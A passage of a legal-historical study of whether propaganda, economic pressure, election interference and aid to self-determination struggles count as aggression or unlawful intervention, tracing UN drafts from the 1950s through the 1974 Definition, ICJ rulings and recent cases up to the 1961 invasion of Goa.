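In September 1936 a League of Nations conference adopted a convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. Each party had to stop transmissions from its territory that incited people in another party's territory to disturb order or security there. It also had to keep its stations from inciting war against another party, and to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcasters knew, or ought to have known, were false. The convention made such broadcasts treaty breaches but did not call them aggression. Germany, Italy and Japan did not join. The Soviet Union signed in 1936 but ratified only in the 1980s, when Britain and France were withdrawing.

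The Nuremberg tribunal had to decide whether propagandists had taken part in planning aggressive war. It acquitted Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, of conspiring to wage aggressive war because he did not belong to Hitler's inner circle of advisers and was not closely involved in the policies that led to war. It sentenced him to death for crimes against humanity because he had kept calling for the extermination of the Jews when he knew it was under way.

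Hans Fritzsche, a popular radio commentator, had run the propaganda ministry's press division and later its radio division. The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted him on every count. It found that he had passed on instructions without making policy, and that he had broadcast to rouse support for the war rather than to incite atrocities. The Soviet judge dissented. The verdicts left open whether a propagandist who did make policy could be guilty of crimes against peace. Joseph Goebbels, the most likely defendant on such a charge, had killed himself in May 1945.

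In 1947 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to condemn "warmongers", chiefly American, Greek and Turkish ones, and to call on all states to make war propaganda a crime. The United States and its allies objected that this threatened free speech. The Assembly instead unanimously adopted Resolution 110, which condemned propaganda "designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but did not ask governments to punish anyone. The resolution treated propaganda as a possible cause of aggression, not as aggression itself.

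Resolution 380 of November 1950, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the 1956 Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression* (1957), called any aggression the gravest of all crimes against peace, including aggression committed "by fomenting civil strife in the interest of a foreign Power". It also condemned intervention to change another state's government "by the threat or use of force", so delegates could disagree about whether it covered subversion without violence.

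### The Soviet draft of 1953

The UN Secretary-General's report *Question of defining aggression* (October 1952) reprints a Soviet draft definition from that January, which covered only armed acts and support for armed bands. Other delegations criticised the draft for leaving out subversion. The report quotes Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain as saying that Hitler's conquest of Austria and Czechoslovakia had shown subversion to be the most effective weapon in some cases. Van Glabbeke of Belgium recalled that Hitler had sent army technicians into Austria disguised as tourists, to seize communications and help a friendly party take power. Canada, India, Iran and Indonesia were among the other states that supported the idea of indirect aggression. Bolivia proposed that the definition include inciting another country's people to rebellion for the benefit of a foreign power.

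In August 1953 the Soviet Union added what these critics had asked for, and a good deal more. The revised draft named indirect, economic and ideological aggression alongside the armed kind. According to the version of October 1954 in the United Nations' *Question of defining aggression* (1954), which differs from the 1953 text only in drafting, a state commits indirect aggression if it:

- encourages subversive activity against another state, such as terrorism or "diversionary acts" (the Russian term for sabotage)
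- promotes the fomenting of civil war in another state
- promotes an internal upheaval in another state, or a change of policy in the aggressor's favour

It commits ideological aggression if it:

- encourages propaganda for war
- encourages propaganda in favour of using atomic, chemical, bacterial or other weapons of mass destruction
- promotes fascist or Nazi views, racial or national exclusiveness, or hatred and contempt for other peoples

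These clauses were broad. Most diplomacy aims to change another state's policy, and the draft did not require that the change be sought through violence or even secrecy. The list of ideological offences also suited its sponsor. It might have covered a Western minister who publicly defended nuclear retaliation, on the ground that this encouraged propaganda for atomic weapons, but it did not cover a broadcast praising communist revolution unless the broadcast preached war or hatred. The new list also lacked the clause that the Lebanese delegate had requested in 1952, on propaganda "intended to overthrow economic, social or political systems".

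The draft also applied the first-use test unevenly. A state committed armed or economic aggression only if it was the *first* to do one of the listed acts. The paragraphs on indirect and ideological aggression omit the word "first", so a state that answered hostile propaganda with its own would apparently have been an aggressor too.

### Would words justify an armed reply?

Sweden made the main objection in a letter of July 1954, arguing that a wider concept of aggression would also widen the right of self-defence. If the Soviet draft became law, a state could claim the right to use armed force because its neighbour promoted fascist propaganda. Sweden concluded from the wording of Article 51 that only an armed attack was aggression. In 1956 the Yugoslav delegate warned that including economic or ideological aggression could allow preventive war and help governments justify "so-called liberation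 crusades".

The Soviet delegate replied that only armed aggression gave a state the right to use force in self-defence. The draft's wording partly supported him, since it used the word "attacker" only for a state that committed the armed acts. Syria thought the Soviet draft was the most complete one proposed, but complained that it did not specify when a victim could take up arms at once, or what remedies the victim had against the other kinds of aggression. Syria proposed a definition in two parts, with a right of armed self-defence attached only to the first.

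The Swedish fear had some basis, because some delegates did want a right of self-defence against more than armed attacks. In 1952 the Dutch delegate, Bernard Röling, reasoned that if self-defence rests on self-preservation, a state must be able to defend itself against indirect aggression as well. Peru's representative maintained in 1956 that self-defence was justified against all acts of aggression. Fitzmaurice gave the example of a state that sends several million unarmed men into a small neighbour. They could take over its nerve centres without firing a shot, and he thought the neighbour would have reason to defend itself. His argument is a good one for an invasion by unarmed men, but it does not extend to radio programmes.

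The Soviet reply is a correct reading of Article 51, but it offers limited protection in practice, because a government that believes it is under attack decides for itself whether to fight. If the UN had classed propaganda as aggression, such a government could have described its use of force as resistance to aggression.

### Are ideas a kind of force?

Many delegations also thought ideological aggression did not fit the UN Charter. They read Article 39 as listing threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression in order of seriousness. On that reading, calling a propaganda campaign aggression would rank it above a breach of the peace, which could involve fighting. Mexico suggested that subversion and propaganda should count only if they involved force or accompanied it. The Security Council could still deal with a dangerous campaign as a threat to the peace.

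Some opponents of a separate clause on subversion even relied on Resolution 380. They argued that "use of force" already included hidden force, so a definition based on force would cover subversion to the extent that a foreign power had used force. The clause would add only subversion without force, which they wanted to exclude.

China's delegate, who represented the Nationalist government that had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949, found this complacent. He said armed attack was the form of aggression that least needed defining, and that subversion was gradually replacing it as a way of destroying a state's independence. A definition confined to armed attack, he argued, would create the illusion that the UN had defined aggression. As a compromise, China's 1954 draft treated organised efforts to overthrow another state's institutions by violence as aggression, but allowed the victim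 to respond only with "measures, other than armed attack". This met the Swedish objection fairly well, but someone would still have to decide which political activities a foreign government had organised and whether their aim was violent.

The Secretary-General's 1952 report acknowledged that propaganda that spreads a doctrine or discredits a government abroad is sometimes hard to distinguish from propaganda that incites civil strife. The Greek delegate, Spiropoulos, had asked how "fomenting civil strife" applied to speeches and articles published in another country. The report then quoted Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and impart ideas "through any media and regardless of frontiers". A government that wanted to jam foreign news could easily have described that news as ideological aggression.

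By 1969 the Soviet Union had dropped economic and ideological aggression from its own draft definition and limited indirect aggression to subversion that involved armed force. Article 1 of the 1974 Definition excluded economic and ideological aggression, along with unarmed subversion, by defining aggression as the use of "armed force".

### Civil strife and propaganda for wars of aggression

States that would not call subversion aggression were more willing to forbid parts of it under other names. In 1951 the International Law Commission made fomenting civil strife a separate offence in its draft Code of Offences against the Peace and Security of Mankind, although it thought a definition of aggression should cover this too. The Commission kept the clause in its revised draft of 1954. Officials would commit the offence if they undertook or encouraged activities "calculated to foment civil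 strife in another State", or tolerated organised activities of that kind.

The Commission did not say how violent "civil strife" had to be. Its Code had no general offence of war propaganda, although it made *direct* incitement to aggression a crime. A commentator who praised conquest in general terms would probably have escaped conviction, as Fritzsche did. In 1954 the General Assembly postponed the Code until it had a definition of aggression, so none of these offences became law through the Code.

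The Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 covers propaganda and subversion under separate principles. The ban on force includes a duty to refrain from "propaganda for wars of aggression". The principle of non-intervention forbids states to organise, assist, finance, incite or tolerate subversive activities "directed towards the violent overthrow" of another state's regime, or to interfere in that state's civil strife.

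Suppose Northland's state radio broadcasts to neighbouring Southland. If its presenters urge listeners to storm the barracks and depose the president, Northland is inciting violent overthrow and breaches the Declaration's rule on intervention. If they tell audiences at home that Northland should conquer Southland, that is propaganda for a war of aggression. If they only lie about the president before an election, neither rule clearly applies, and lawyers would have to ask whether the broadcasts were coercive. The Declaration's wording also does not cover propaganda for a limited air strike or a blockade that falls short of war. The duty on propaganda binds states, so it does not directly apply to a private television channel.

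None of these broadcasts is aggression under the 1974 Definition. Southland could protest, break off relations or broadcast its own programmes in reply, but it could not bomb the transmitter.

### Article 20 and the states that refused it

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty, applies to private speech. Article 20(1) provides that "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law", so each party must restrain its citizens and newspapers as well as its officials. The article does not define "propaganda" or "war". In 1983 the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, interpreted it as covering propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or another breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter. It added that people may still advocate self-defence or a people's right to self-determination.

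Many democracies did not accept the duty in full. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden made reservations, which a state uses to exclude or limit part of a treaty when it joins. Finland explained that it had voted against the ban in 1961 because it might endanger freedom of expression. The United States declared that Article 20 did not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Australia, Britain and New Zealand reserved the right not to pass further laws on the subject. France accepted the article but took "war" to mean only war contrary to international law.

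The reservations leave a large gap in the treaty, but Russia's experience suggests that a strict law may achieve little. A government that starts a war also controls the prosecutors who decide which speech about it is unlawful. The Russian criminal code punishes public calls for an aggressive war, with heavier penalties for officials and for people who use the mass media, but this did not restrain Russian state television in 2022. Within days of invading Ukraine, Russia instead made it a crime, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison, to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and courts convicted people who had criticised the war.

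### The European ban on RT and Sputnik

The European Union banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The ban covered cable, satellite and internet distribution, and the EU later extended it to many other outlets. The EU's member governments said a systematic Russian campaign of distortion threatened public order and security in the Union. They allowed the outlets' staff to keep doing research and interviews in Europe, and said the ban would last until both the aggression against Ukraine and the propaganda ended.

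RT France challenged the ban in the EU's General Court. It argued that the governments had no power to impose the ban, had not heard its side first, and had violated its freedom of expression. The court dismissed the case in July 2022. It found the ban proportionate because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France, under the Russian state's control, had given one-sided support to the invasion. The judges also drew on Article 20(1) of the Covenant, reasoning that propaganda for war includes sustained support for an unlawful war already in progress, especially from media the aggressor controls.

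The EU banned the outlets because of Russia's aggression, but it did not have to classify the broadcasts themselves as aggression. It used its power to impose sanctions under its common foreign and security policy. This allowed Denmark, Finland and Sweden to join the unanimous decision without giving up their reservations to Article 20(1). It also meant that governments, rather than independent media regulators, decided which channels to close, and the European Federation of Journalists warned of a spiral of censorship. Russia retaliated in June 2024 by blocking access to 81 European media outlets.

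## When is economic or political pressure unlawful if no force is used?

Besides restricting broadcasting, the European Union's sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine froze Russian central bank reserves and cut off much of the trade between Europe and Russia. Governments regularly pressure each other through tariffs, embargoes, visa bans and aid cuts, and most of this pressure is lawful. Since 1945, economically weaker states have tried to outlaw its harshest forms by having them classed as force or aggression. Both attempts failed, and these states had to settle for a rule that prohibits coercion without defining it.

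### Brazil's amendment and Bolivia's draft

At San Francisco in 1945, Brazil proposed that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter should forbid "the threat or use of economic measures" as well as force, if the measures conflicted with the UN's purposes. Brosche (1974), in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure against Chile*, reports that delegates rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2. The vote suggests that they meant the article to cover only armed force, and most lawyers read it that way. Brosche thinks the vote leaves some doubt, because the American delegate described the article as an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition".

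The wording of the UN Charter does not settle whether "force" in Article 2(4) includes economic or political pressure. Some articles refer to "armed force", so "force" alone might mean something wider. But Article 44 also uses "force" alone, and there the word clearly refers to troops. Developing countries and the Soviet bloc preferred the wider meaning, arguing that a country that depends on a single crop can lose its independence through economic pressure as well as through invasion.

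Bolivia, which depended heavily on tin exports, proposed a draft definition of aggression in January 1952, which the United Nations reprinted that October. The draft covered unilateral action that put a state's security at risk by depriving it of income from fair trade or endangering its basic economy. Bolivia's delegate, Iturralde, argued that states were equal in law but not in wealth, so strong states could pressure weak ones into unfair treaties. Iturralde considered a treaty made unjust by such pressure to be a form of aggression.

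Gerald Fitzmaurice replied for Britain that no country had to sell its goods to another unless it had agreed to do so. He thought Bolivia's wording was so vague that an ordinary tariff or import quota could count as aggression, and pointed out that it would also extend the Security Council's powers under Article 39. Moussa of Egypt objected that any definition beyond armed attack would depart from the Charter, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. The Secretary-General's report added that the richer party has an advantage in every trade agreement, and that nobody could remove this advantage without changing the whole structure of international society.

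Some states still wanted a definition of aggression to cover economic pressure. The Soviet draft of 1953 included economic blockades and attempts to stop a state from nationalising its own resources. In comments published by the UN in 1954, Argentina thought it unwise to define aggression while the law was still developing, but wanted any definition adopted to include economic aggression. According to the UN's 1957 report, many delegations feared that if embargoes counted as aggression, the victim might claim the right to go to war in self-defence. They had the same fear about propaganda. The 1974 Definition covers only armed force.

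### The sentence on economic coercion

Latin American states had more success with the principle of non-intervention. The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States forbids coercive measures "of an economic or political character" that are meant to force another state's will and obtain advantages from it. The UN General Assembly used similar words in its 1965 declaration on intervention, adopted by 109 votes to none with Britain abstaining, and in the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970.

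Under the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, no state may use economic, political or other measures to coerce another state in order to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to secure advantages from it. The 1965 Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention joins these two purposes with "or" instead of "and". Read strictly, the 1970 wording would therefore not cover a state that imposes an embargo on principle, without seeking any advantage for itself. Neither declaration defines "coerce".

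In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, ten Arab oil producers agreed to cut output by at least five per cent a month until Israel withdrew from the territory it had occupied in 1967. Several of them stopped all oil shipments to the United States, and later to the Netherlands. This looks like coercion because it tied serious harm to a political demand. Richard Gardner, an American law professor, proposed responding with the same kind of pressure by denying American exports and aid to countries that withheld raw materials.

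The other dispute concerned Chile, which was taking over American-owned copper mines. In 1971 the US Export-Import Bank put off a $21 million loan for three Boeing airliners until it knew more about Chile's plans for compensation. Chile's ambassador called this a "blatant attempt to pressure the Chilean government". It probably was, but the bank had no duty to lend Chile the money.

Brosche points out that some pressure is useful. The United States pressed South Vietnam to sign an armistice with the North, and the two superpowers pressed the parties in the Middle East to end the 1973 war. He concludes that a ban on every kind of economic and political pressure would be "a mere illusion".

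### The American embargo on Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice could have clarified the rule in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's complaint about American economic measures as well as support for the contras. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a total trade embargo in May 1985. The Court said only that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the customary principle of non-intervention.

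In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that US economic measures against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention. It gave no reasons, perhaps because states disagreed so much about economic coercion. It did find that the US embargo broke the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. In practice, a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless it has promised not to.

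The Court ruled only on the measures Nicaragua complained about, so it did not hold that economic pressure can never be intervention. But later practice makes a wider prohibition hard to establish. The General Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, and the United States has kept it in place. Western governments regularly impose sanctions and maintain that they are lawful.

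### Which choices are free?

The same judgment sets out the general two-part test for unlawful intervention. The interference must concern a matter that the state may "decide freely", such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

A state has no free choice about what international law already requires or forbids. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies closed their borders and airspace to Qatar and made thirteen demands. Qatar was free to decide whether to host a Turkish military base or keep the television network Al Jazeera on the air, so the demands to close them interfered with its free choices. The demand that Qatar stop supporting terrorist groups did not interfere with a free choice if Qatar was in fact supporting them, because no state has a right to do so.

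Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, uses this part of the test to explain why the sanctions on Russia are not unlawful intervention. Russia has no right to invade Ukraine, so states that press it to withdraw are not interfering with a choice it is legally free to make, however severe the sanctions are. The sanctions could still breach other rules, such as trade law or human rights. Milanovic accepts that this leaves each government to judge whether the other has broken the law, and that a government may itself be guilty of intervention if it judges wrongly. His argument works well for an open invasion, but it protects a state less when that state's obligations are unclear.

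The second part of the test, coercion, is harder to apply. According to the Cyber Policy Portal's summary of its position, Denmark accepts that coercion is an element of intervention but points out that neither treaties nor customary law define it. Lawyers generally agree that using force or funding rebels is coercive and that mere persuasion is not. Milanovic argues that the term covers two things, a threat that pressures a state to choose differently and an act that deprives it of control over the choice.

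### Threats that bend a choice

Milanovic calls the first kind of coercion extortion, in which one state demands something of another and threatens to harm it if it refuses. The harm need not be related to the demand, so a government might threaten a neighbour's fruit exports to change how that neighbour votes at the UN. The threat is coercive even if it is a bluff or the victim does not give in. Qatar, for example, was rich enough to hold out until the blockade ended in 2021, but its wealth should not make the blockade lawful.

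The main difficulty is deciding how serious the threatened harm must be. One answer is to count as coercion only force, support for rebels, and anything else states have specifically agreed to call coercive. This fits the Court's ruling on the US embargo on Nicaragua, but it adds little to the existing ban on force.

A second possibility is to define coercion as pressure that uses unlawful acts or threats of them. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and China then detained two Canadians. If China did this to obtain her release, it was coercing Canada by violating the two men's rights. An embargo that breached a trade treaty would also be coercion. This test is fairly clear, but it adds only a ban on the threats, because the acts are already unlawful.

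Milanovic would go further and include severe harm that would otherwise be lawful. He compares this to blackmail. It is legal to tell someone that their spouse is unfaithful and legal to ask for money, but in many countries it is a crime to demand money for keeping the secret. He admits that severity is a vague test. For many years Greece held up North Macedonia's entry into NATO and the European Union because it objected to the country's name. A state is surely free to choose its own name, but Milanovic does not say whether the harm was severe enough.

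His reading comes closest to what most people mean by coercion. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the Nicaragua judgment, because a total American embargo on such a small country is severe.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has adopted a law close to this wider reading. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, and Lithuanian exporters could no longer get goods through Chinese customs. The European Commission proposed the Anti-Coercion Instrument that December, and the regulation took effect in December 2023.

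Under the instrument, economic coercion exists when a country outside the EU applies or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must interfere with the "legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU or the member state. The EU considers several factors, including how severe and widespread the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern. The last factor helps the EU distinguish its own sanctions from the coercion it objects to.

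The process is deliberately slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether there has been coercion, so the coercing country cannot block a response by winning over a single member. The Union must try to negotiate before it responds. If the talks fail, it can impose tariffs, exclude companies from public contracts, or restrict services and investment.

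In January 2026, President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, six of them members of the European Union. The tariffs would start at 10 per cent in February and rise to 25 per cent in June unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland to the United States. This was a very clear case of coercion, because a state is free to decide whether to give up territory and the tariffs were openly meant to change Denmark's decision. President Macron of France urged the Union to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general, and the Union did not activate the instrument.

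The Union had also chosen not to use the instrument during its 2025 tariff dispute with the United States, so it had never used it by the time the Greenland threat ended. The instrument's supporters say it works as a deterrent. That is possible, but Trump had several reasons to back down, including falling markets and the prospect of ordinary retaliatory tariffs.

### Acts that remove control

Some interference involves no demand or threat. The International Court of Justice treated secretly funding rebels abroad as intervention, though a government that does this may ask nothing of the government the rebels are fighting. Milanovic explains this with his second reading of coercion, in which one state deprives another of control over something the other is entitled to decide. Britain, Australia and New Zealand have described coercion in similar terms in statements on cyber operations.

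The victim need not know about this kind of coercion. A hacker who secretly changes an election result does more damage than one whom officials catch, so it would make little sense to require that the victim notice. Milanovic would also count a failed attempt, since a state that plots a coup should not escape responsibility just because the plot was discovered.

Whether intervention requires intent is more controversial. Suppose a state plants a virus in its rival's military computers, and the virus accidentally spreads to the election commission and disrupts the vote. New Zealand and Germany require an intention to intervene, so for them this would not be intervention. The objection is that the rival loses control of its election either way, and that a government can always claim the damage was an accident. Milanovic leans towards requiring intent, because without that requirement even pollution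 that drifts across a border and forces a neighbour to act might count as intervention.

### Hacking a vote count

Hacking a foreign election to change the vote count is the clearest case of unlawful interference without force. The election is a matter for the state to decide, and the hackers take control of that decision, even without the demand that would make it extortion. In November 2016 Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, called manipulating another country's election results "a clear violation of the rule of non-intervention", and no state has publicly disagreed.

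In May 2014, hackers planted a false result in the computers of Ukraine's election commission that showed a far-right candidate winning the presidency. Officials removed it less than an hour before they were due to publish the results, but Russian state television reported it anyway. Nobody changed the real vote, but on Milanovic's view the attempt would be unlawful if a state was behind it.

During the 2016 American election, Russian officers broke into a voter registration database in Illinois. Investigators found no evidence that they had changed any votes. Most of the Russian effort went into influencing how Americans voted, and the law on that is much less clear.

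### Leaking stolen emails

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and released them through WikiLeaks and other websites. Russia made no demand, so this was not extortion. The operation also did not clearly deprive the United States of control over its election, because Americans still voted as they wished and officials counted their votes correctly.

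Norway takes a stricter view. In 2021 it said that leaking hacked documents to sway public opinion would be unlawful intervention if the aim was to alter an election result. But the leaked emails were largely genuine, and a newspaper that obtained them lawfully could have published them, so the theft is easier to condemn than the effect on voters. Most states that have taken a position think a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty without being coercive, which might cover the break-in. Britain does not accept such a rule, so it has more reason to want a broad definition of coercion.

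The American government was cautious too. In December 2016 it expelled 35 Russian officials, imposed sanctions and accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior", but it did not say that Russia had breached the principle of non-intervention.

### Covert online campaigns

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million people may have seen its posts. Because the agency was a private company, a court would first have to attribute its acts to Russia.

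Lawyers disagree about whether a disinformation campaign is coercive. *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* (Wheatley, 2020) argues that it is if a state uses disinformation to manipulate the views of another state's population. *Prohibition of intervention*, an entry in the cyber law handbook of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, defines coercion more narrowly. It excludes mere persuasion and propaganda, and requires both intent and a causal link between the coercive act and its effect on the target state's affairs.

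Wheatley's argument has some appeal, since a person who hands over money because of a lie has not made a free choice either. But domestic politicians also lie, and few people would say that voters who believe them have lost control of their government. It is also hard to measure how many votes a false post has changed. Germany takes a middle position and compares disinformation to support for insurgents if the disinformation incites riots or civil strife that seriously disrupt an election. New Zealand gives the example of a long, coordinated disinformation campaign that significantly undermines a country's response to a pandemic.

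Romania faced this problem during its 2024 presidential election. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled far behind and declared no campaign spending, won the first round with about 23 per cent of the vote. Intelligence reports that the president declassified on 4 December described a network of some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The reports suggested Russian involvement but gave little proof. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, after Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

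The court relied on Romania's constitution, finding that hidden online promotion had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. That finding did not depend on who paid for the promotion, which mattered because the investigative website Snoop soon reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream Romanian party, had originally paid for one campaign that helped Georgescu. To accuse Russia of intervention, Romania would have to show that the Russian state was behind the rest of the promotion, and probably that it was severe enough to take the election out of Romania's control. US Vice-President Vance said in February 2025 that a democracy was not very strong if foreign digital advertising could destroy it. But a country that discovers the interference in time should not lose its legal claim because it managed to hold a new election, as Romania did in May 2025.

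Buying votes is closer to hacking than to persuasion because it corrupts the election itself. In October 2024 Moldovan police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman, had used Russian money to bribe more than 130,000 people before a referendum on joining the European Union. The proposal passed by fewer than 11,000 votes. Russia denied interfering. Payments to voters that police can trace make it easier to argue that a foreign state controlled the operation and affected the vote than social media posts do.

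Germany made a more typical accusation in December 2025, when it summoned the Russian ambassador over Storm-1516, a campaign of fake videos and websites that had targeted its parliamentary election that February. The videos made false claims about leading candidates, but the vote went ahead normally. This would probably not be intervention under a test that requires a severe loss of control.

### Open advocacy

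A foreign leader who openly supports a candidate or a policy does not coerce anyone. In April 2016 President Obama visited London and urged British voters to stay in the European Union. Many people who wanted to leave resented this, but they knew who was speaking and could take that into account. Such persuasion does not take away anyone's control over the decision, and without a threat it is not extortion.

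Obama also said that Britain would be "in the back of the queue" for an American trade deal if it left the European Union. This was closer to a threat, though Britain had no right to a quick deal and Obama could say he was only describing how long negotiations take.

President Trump made the link much more explicit in October 2025, when he said that the United States would not be generous with Argentina if President Javier Milei's side lost that month's legislative elections. Trump's government had just arranged a $20 billion currency swap to support the Argentine peso. In November he endorsed Nasry Asfura for president of Honduras and suggested that the United States would not provide money if Asfura lost. Milei's and Asfura's parties both won their elections.

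These statements fit the extortion reading better than most covert campaigns do. Each concerned the choice of a government and warned of a real loss if voters chose against Trump's wishes. A state chooses its leaders through its voters, so the reading can apply even though Trump addressed voters rather than their governments. A stronger objection is that the Court did not treat the withdrawal of aid as intervention in the Nicaragua judgment. Milanovic's severity test might give a different answer for Argentina, because losing the support could have set off a financial crisis.

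### What if coercion were not required?

The coercion test permits much interference that people find objectionable. A state can usually impose an embargo or withhold loans, and on narrower readings of the test it can also publish stolen emails or spread lies to foreign voters. Other rules prohibit some of this, since an embargo may break a treaty, and hacking and vote-buying are crimes under national law. But a careful government can avoid breaking most of these rules and still do serious damage.

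There is a reasonable argument that the Court should not have required coercion for an intervention to be unlawful. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids "armed intervention and all other forms of interference", and uses "coerce" only in a later sentence. Some scholars conclude from the history of the Latin American treaties and the UN declarations that the non-intervention rule was originally broader.

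If interfering in another state's free choices were enough to break the law, Obama's speech in London would have been unlawful. So would an ambassador's campaign for a trade agreement, a grant to a struggling foreign newspaper, or a small island state's appeal to voters in a large country to cut emissions faster than any treaty requires. Criticising torture or an invasion would still be lawful, since no state is free to do these things. Authoritarian governments already accuse foreign charities and broadcasters of interference, and under this rule they would often be right.

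A rule against deception would be narrower. It could forbid states from posing as another country's citizens or hiding payments to its politicians, while still allowing open advocacy. It would cover the fake American accounts of 2016 and the payments in Moldova without requiring proof that they changed the result. But it would also forbid secret funding for dissidents in a dictatorship, who might go to prison if the source became known. It would not cover embargoes, which governments announce. No state that has published a position on cyber operations has proposed dropping the coercion requirement.

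## Does the definition exempt struggles for self-determination?

Foreign help for a government's opponents is harder to judge when it includes weapons. While states were negotiating the 1974 Definition, Portugal was fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, and neighbouring African states gave those movements bases and supply routes. That help might have made the neighbours aggressors under Article 3(g). Many African, Arab and communist states wanted the Definition to rule this out, but the resulting Article 7 gave them much less than they had asked for.

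### The wording of Article 7

Self-determination is a people's right to choose its own political status. Under Article 7, nothing in the UN General Assembly's Definition, "and in particular article 3", could prejudice this right for peoples "forcibly deprived" of it, "particularly" those under "colonial and racist régimes or other forms of alien domination". The article also preserves their right to "struggle" for self-determination and to ask for and accept "support", as far as the UN Charter's principles and the Friendly Relations Declaration allow.

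Colonies are the clearest case. The "racist régimes" of the day were the white-minority governments of South Africa and Rhodesia. "Alien domination" is vaguer. Syria, part of whose territory Israel occupied, preferred an earlier draft that mentioned peoples under military occupation. Yugoslavia wanted to delete "forcibly" so that the article would also cover peoples who had lost their rights by subtler means. The word "particularly" leaves the list open, and the article gives no test for whether a group qualifies. A government can therefore say that it is helping an oppressed people in a neighbouring country, as Russia did in the Donbas.

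The article also leaves open what a people may do and what others may do to help it. "Struggle" could mean strikes or guerrilla war, and "support" could mean money, rifles or an army. The article requires both to conform to the Charter and the Friendly Relations Declaration, but this does little to narrow them. The Declaration refers back to the Charter, allowing peoples to seek and receive support in accordance with it, and the Charter forbids force between states but does not mention wars of independence.

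A colonial power that sent its army against the people of a colony did not commit aggression under Article 1, which covers only force against another state. Such force could still be unlawful. In the Definition's preamble, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use armed force to deprive peoples of self-determination.

### How both sides came to accept it

Opponents of an exemption made their case in a 1970 committee debate, which Derechos reprints. They argued that the definition dealt with force between states, so a colonial revolt already fell outside it and an exemption would matter only for outside states. They did not accept that an attack by one state on another stopped being aggression merely because it took place in a "self-determination context". They also thought a state was entitled to put down a rebellion on its own territory.

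Supporters replied that a colony was not the colonial power's own territory. They regarded colonised peoples as victims of a permanent attack who could rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51, so a state that helped them was assisting a lawful act and committed no offence. They pointed out that the Organization of African Unity recognised a right of dependent peoples to support from independent African states. Without a clause on self-determination, those states could count as aggressors under the Definition.

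The supporters were right about this danger, but the idea of a permanent attack is hard to limit. If a centuries-old conquest still counts as an armed attack, many governments could find a reason to go to war over their borders.

Delegates also disagreed about which peoples to include. The "dependent peoples" in the Soviet draft were those covered by Resolution 1514, the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on ending colonial rule. The thirteen-Power draft did not mention force, but it referred to sovereignty and territorial integrity as well as self-determination. Its supporters took this wording to cover occupied peoples. Some delegates wanted to protect all oppressed peoples. Others objected that a democracy could then overthrow any dictatorship whose people it considered oppressed.

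The United Nations' *Report of the Sixth Committee* (1971) records that some delegates who thought self-determination had no place in the Definition suggested that the drafters could at least copy or cite the Friendly Relations Declaration, a text that states had already agreed on. Article 7 follows this suggestion.

In their closing statements in 1974, published by the UN General Assembly, delegates interpreted the article quite differently. The Soviet delegate said that colonised peoples could take up arms and receive political and material aid. Algeria treated their struggle as equivalent to self-defence and thought that every UN member had a right and a duty to assist them. Canada accepted only peaceful struggle. The United States could agree to the article because it did not mention force. The American delegate added that even an express mention would not have made it lawful for a state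 to use force on a people's behalf, and at most might have served as advice to the Security Council to consider that state's purposes.

The American reading fits the text better, because a saving clause does not create new rights. But the other side could reply that the right already existed. In 1973 the General Assembly had affirmed the legitimacy of struggle against colonial rule "by all available means, including armed struggle", though many Western states voted against that resolution or abstained.

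### Goa and East Pakistan

India had already used anti-colonial arguments to justify an invasion. Portugal had ruled Goa, on India's west coast, since the sixteenth century, and after India became independent in 1947, Portugal refused to discuss leaving. On 18 December 1961 Indian troops invaded Goa and two smaller Portuguese territories, Daman and Diu. The Portuguese surrendered the next day.

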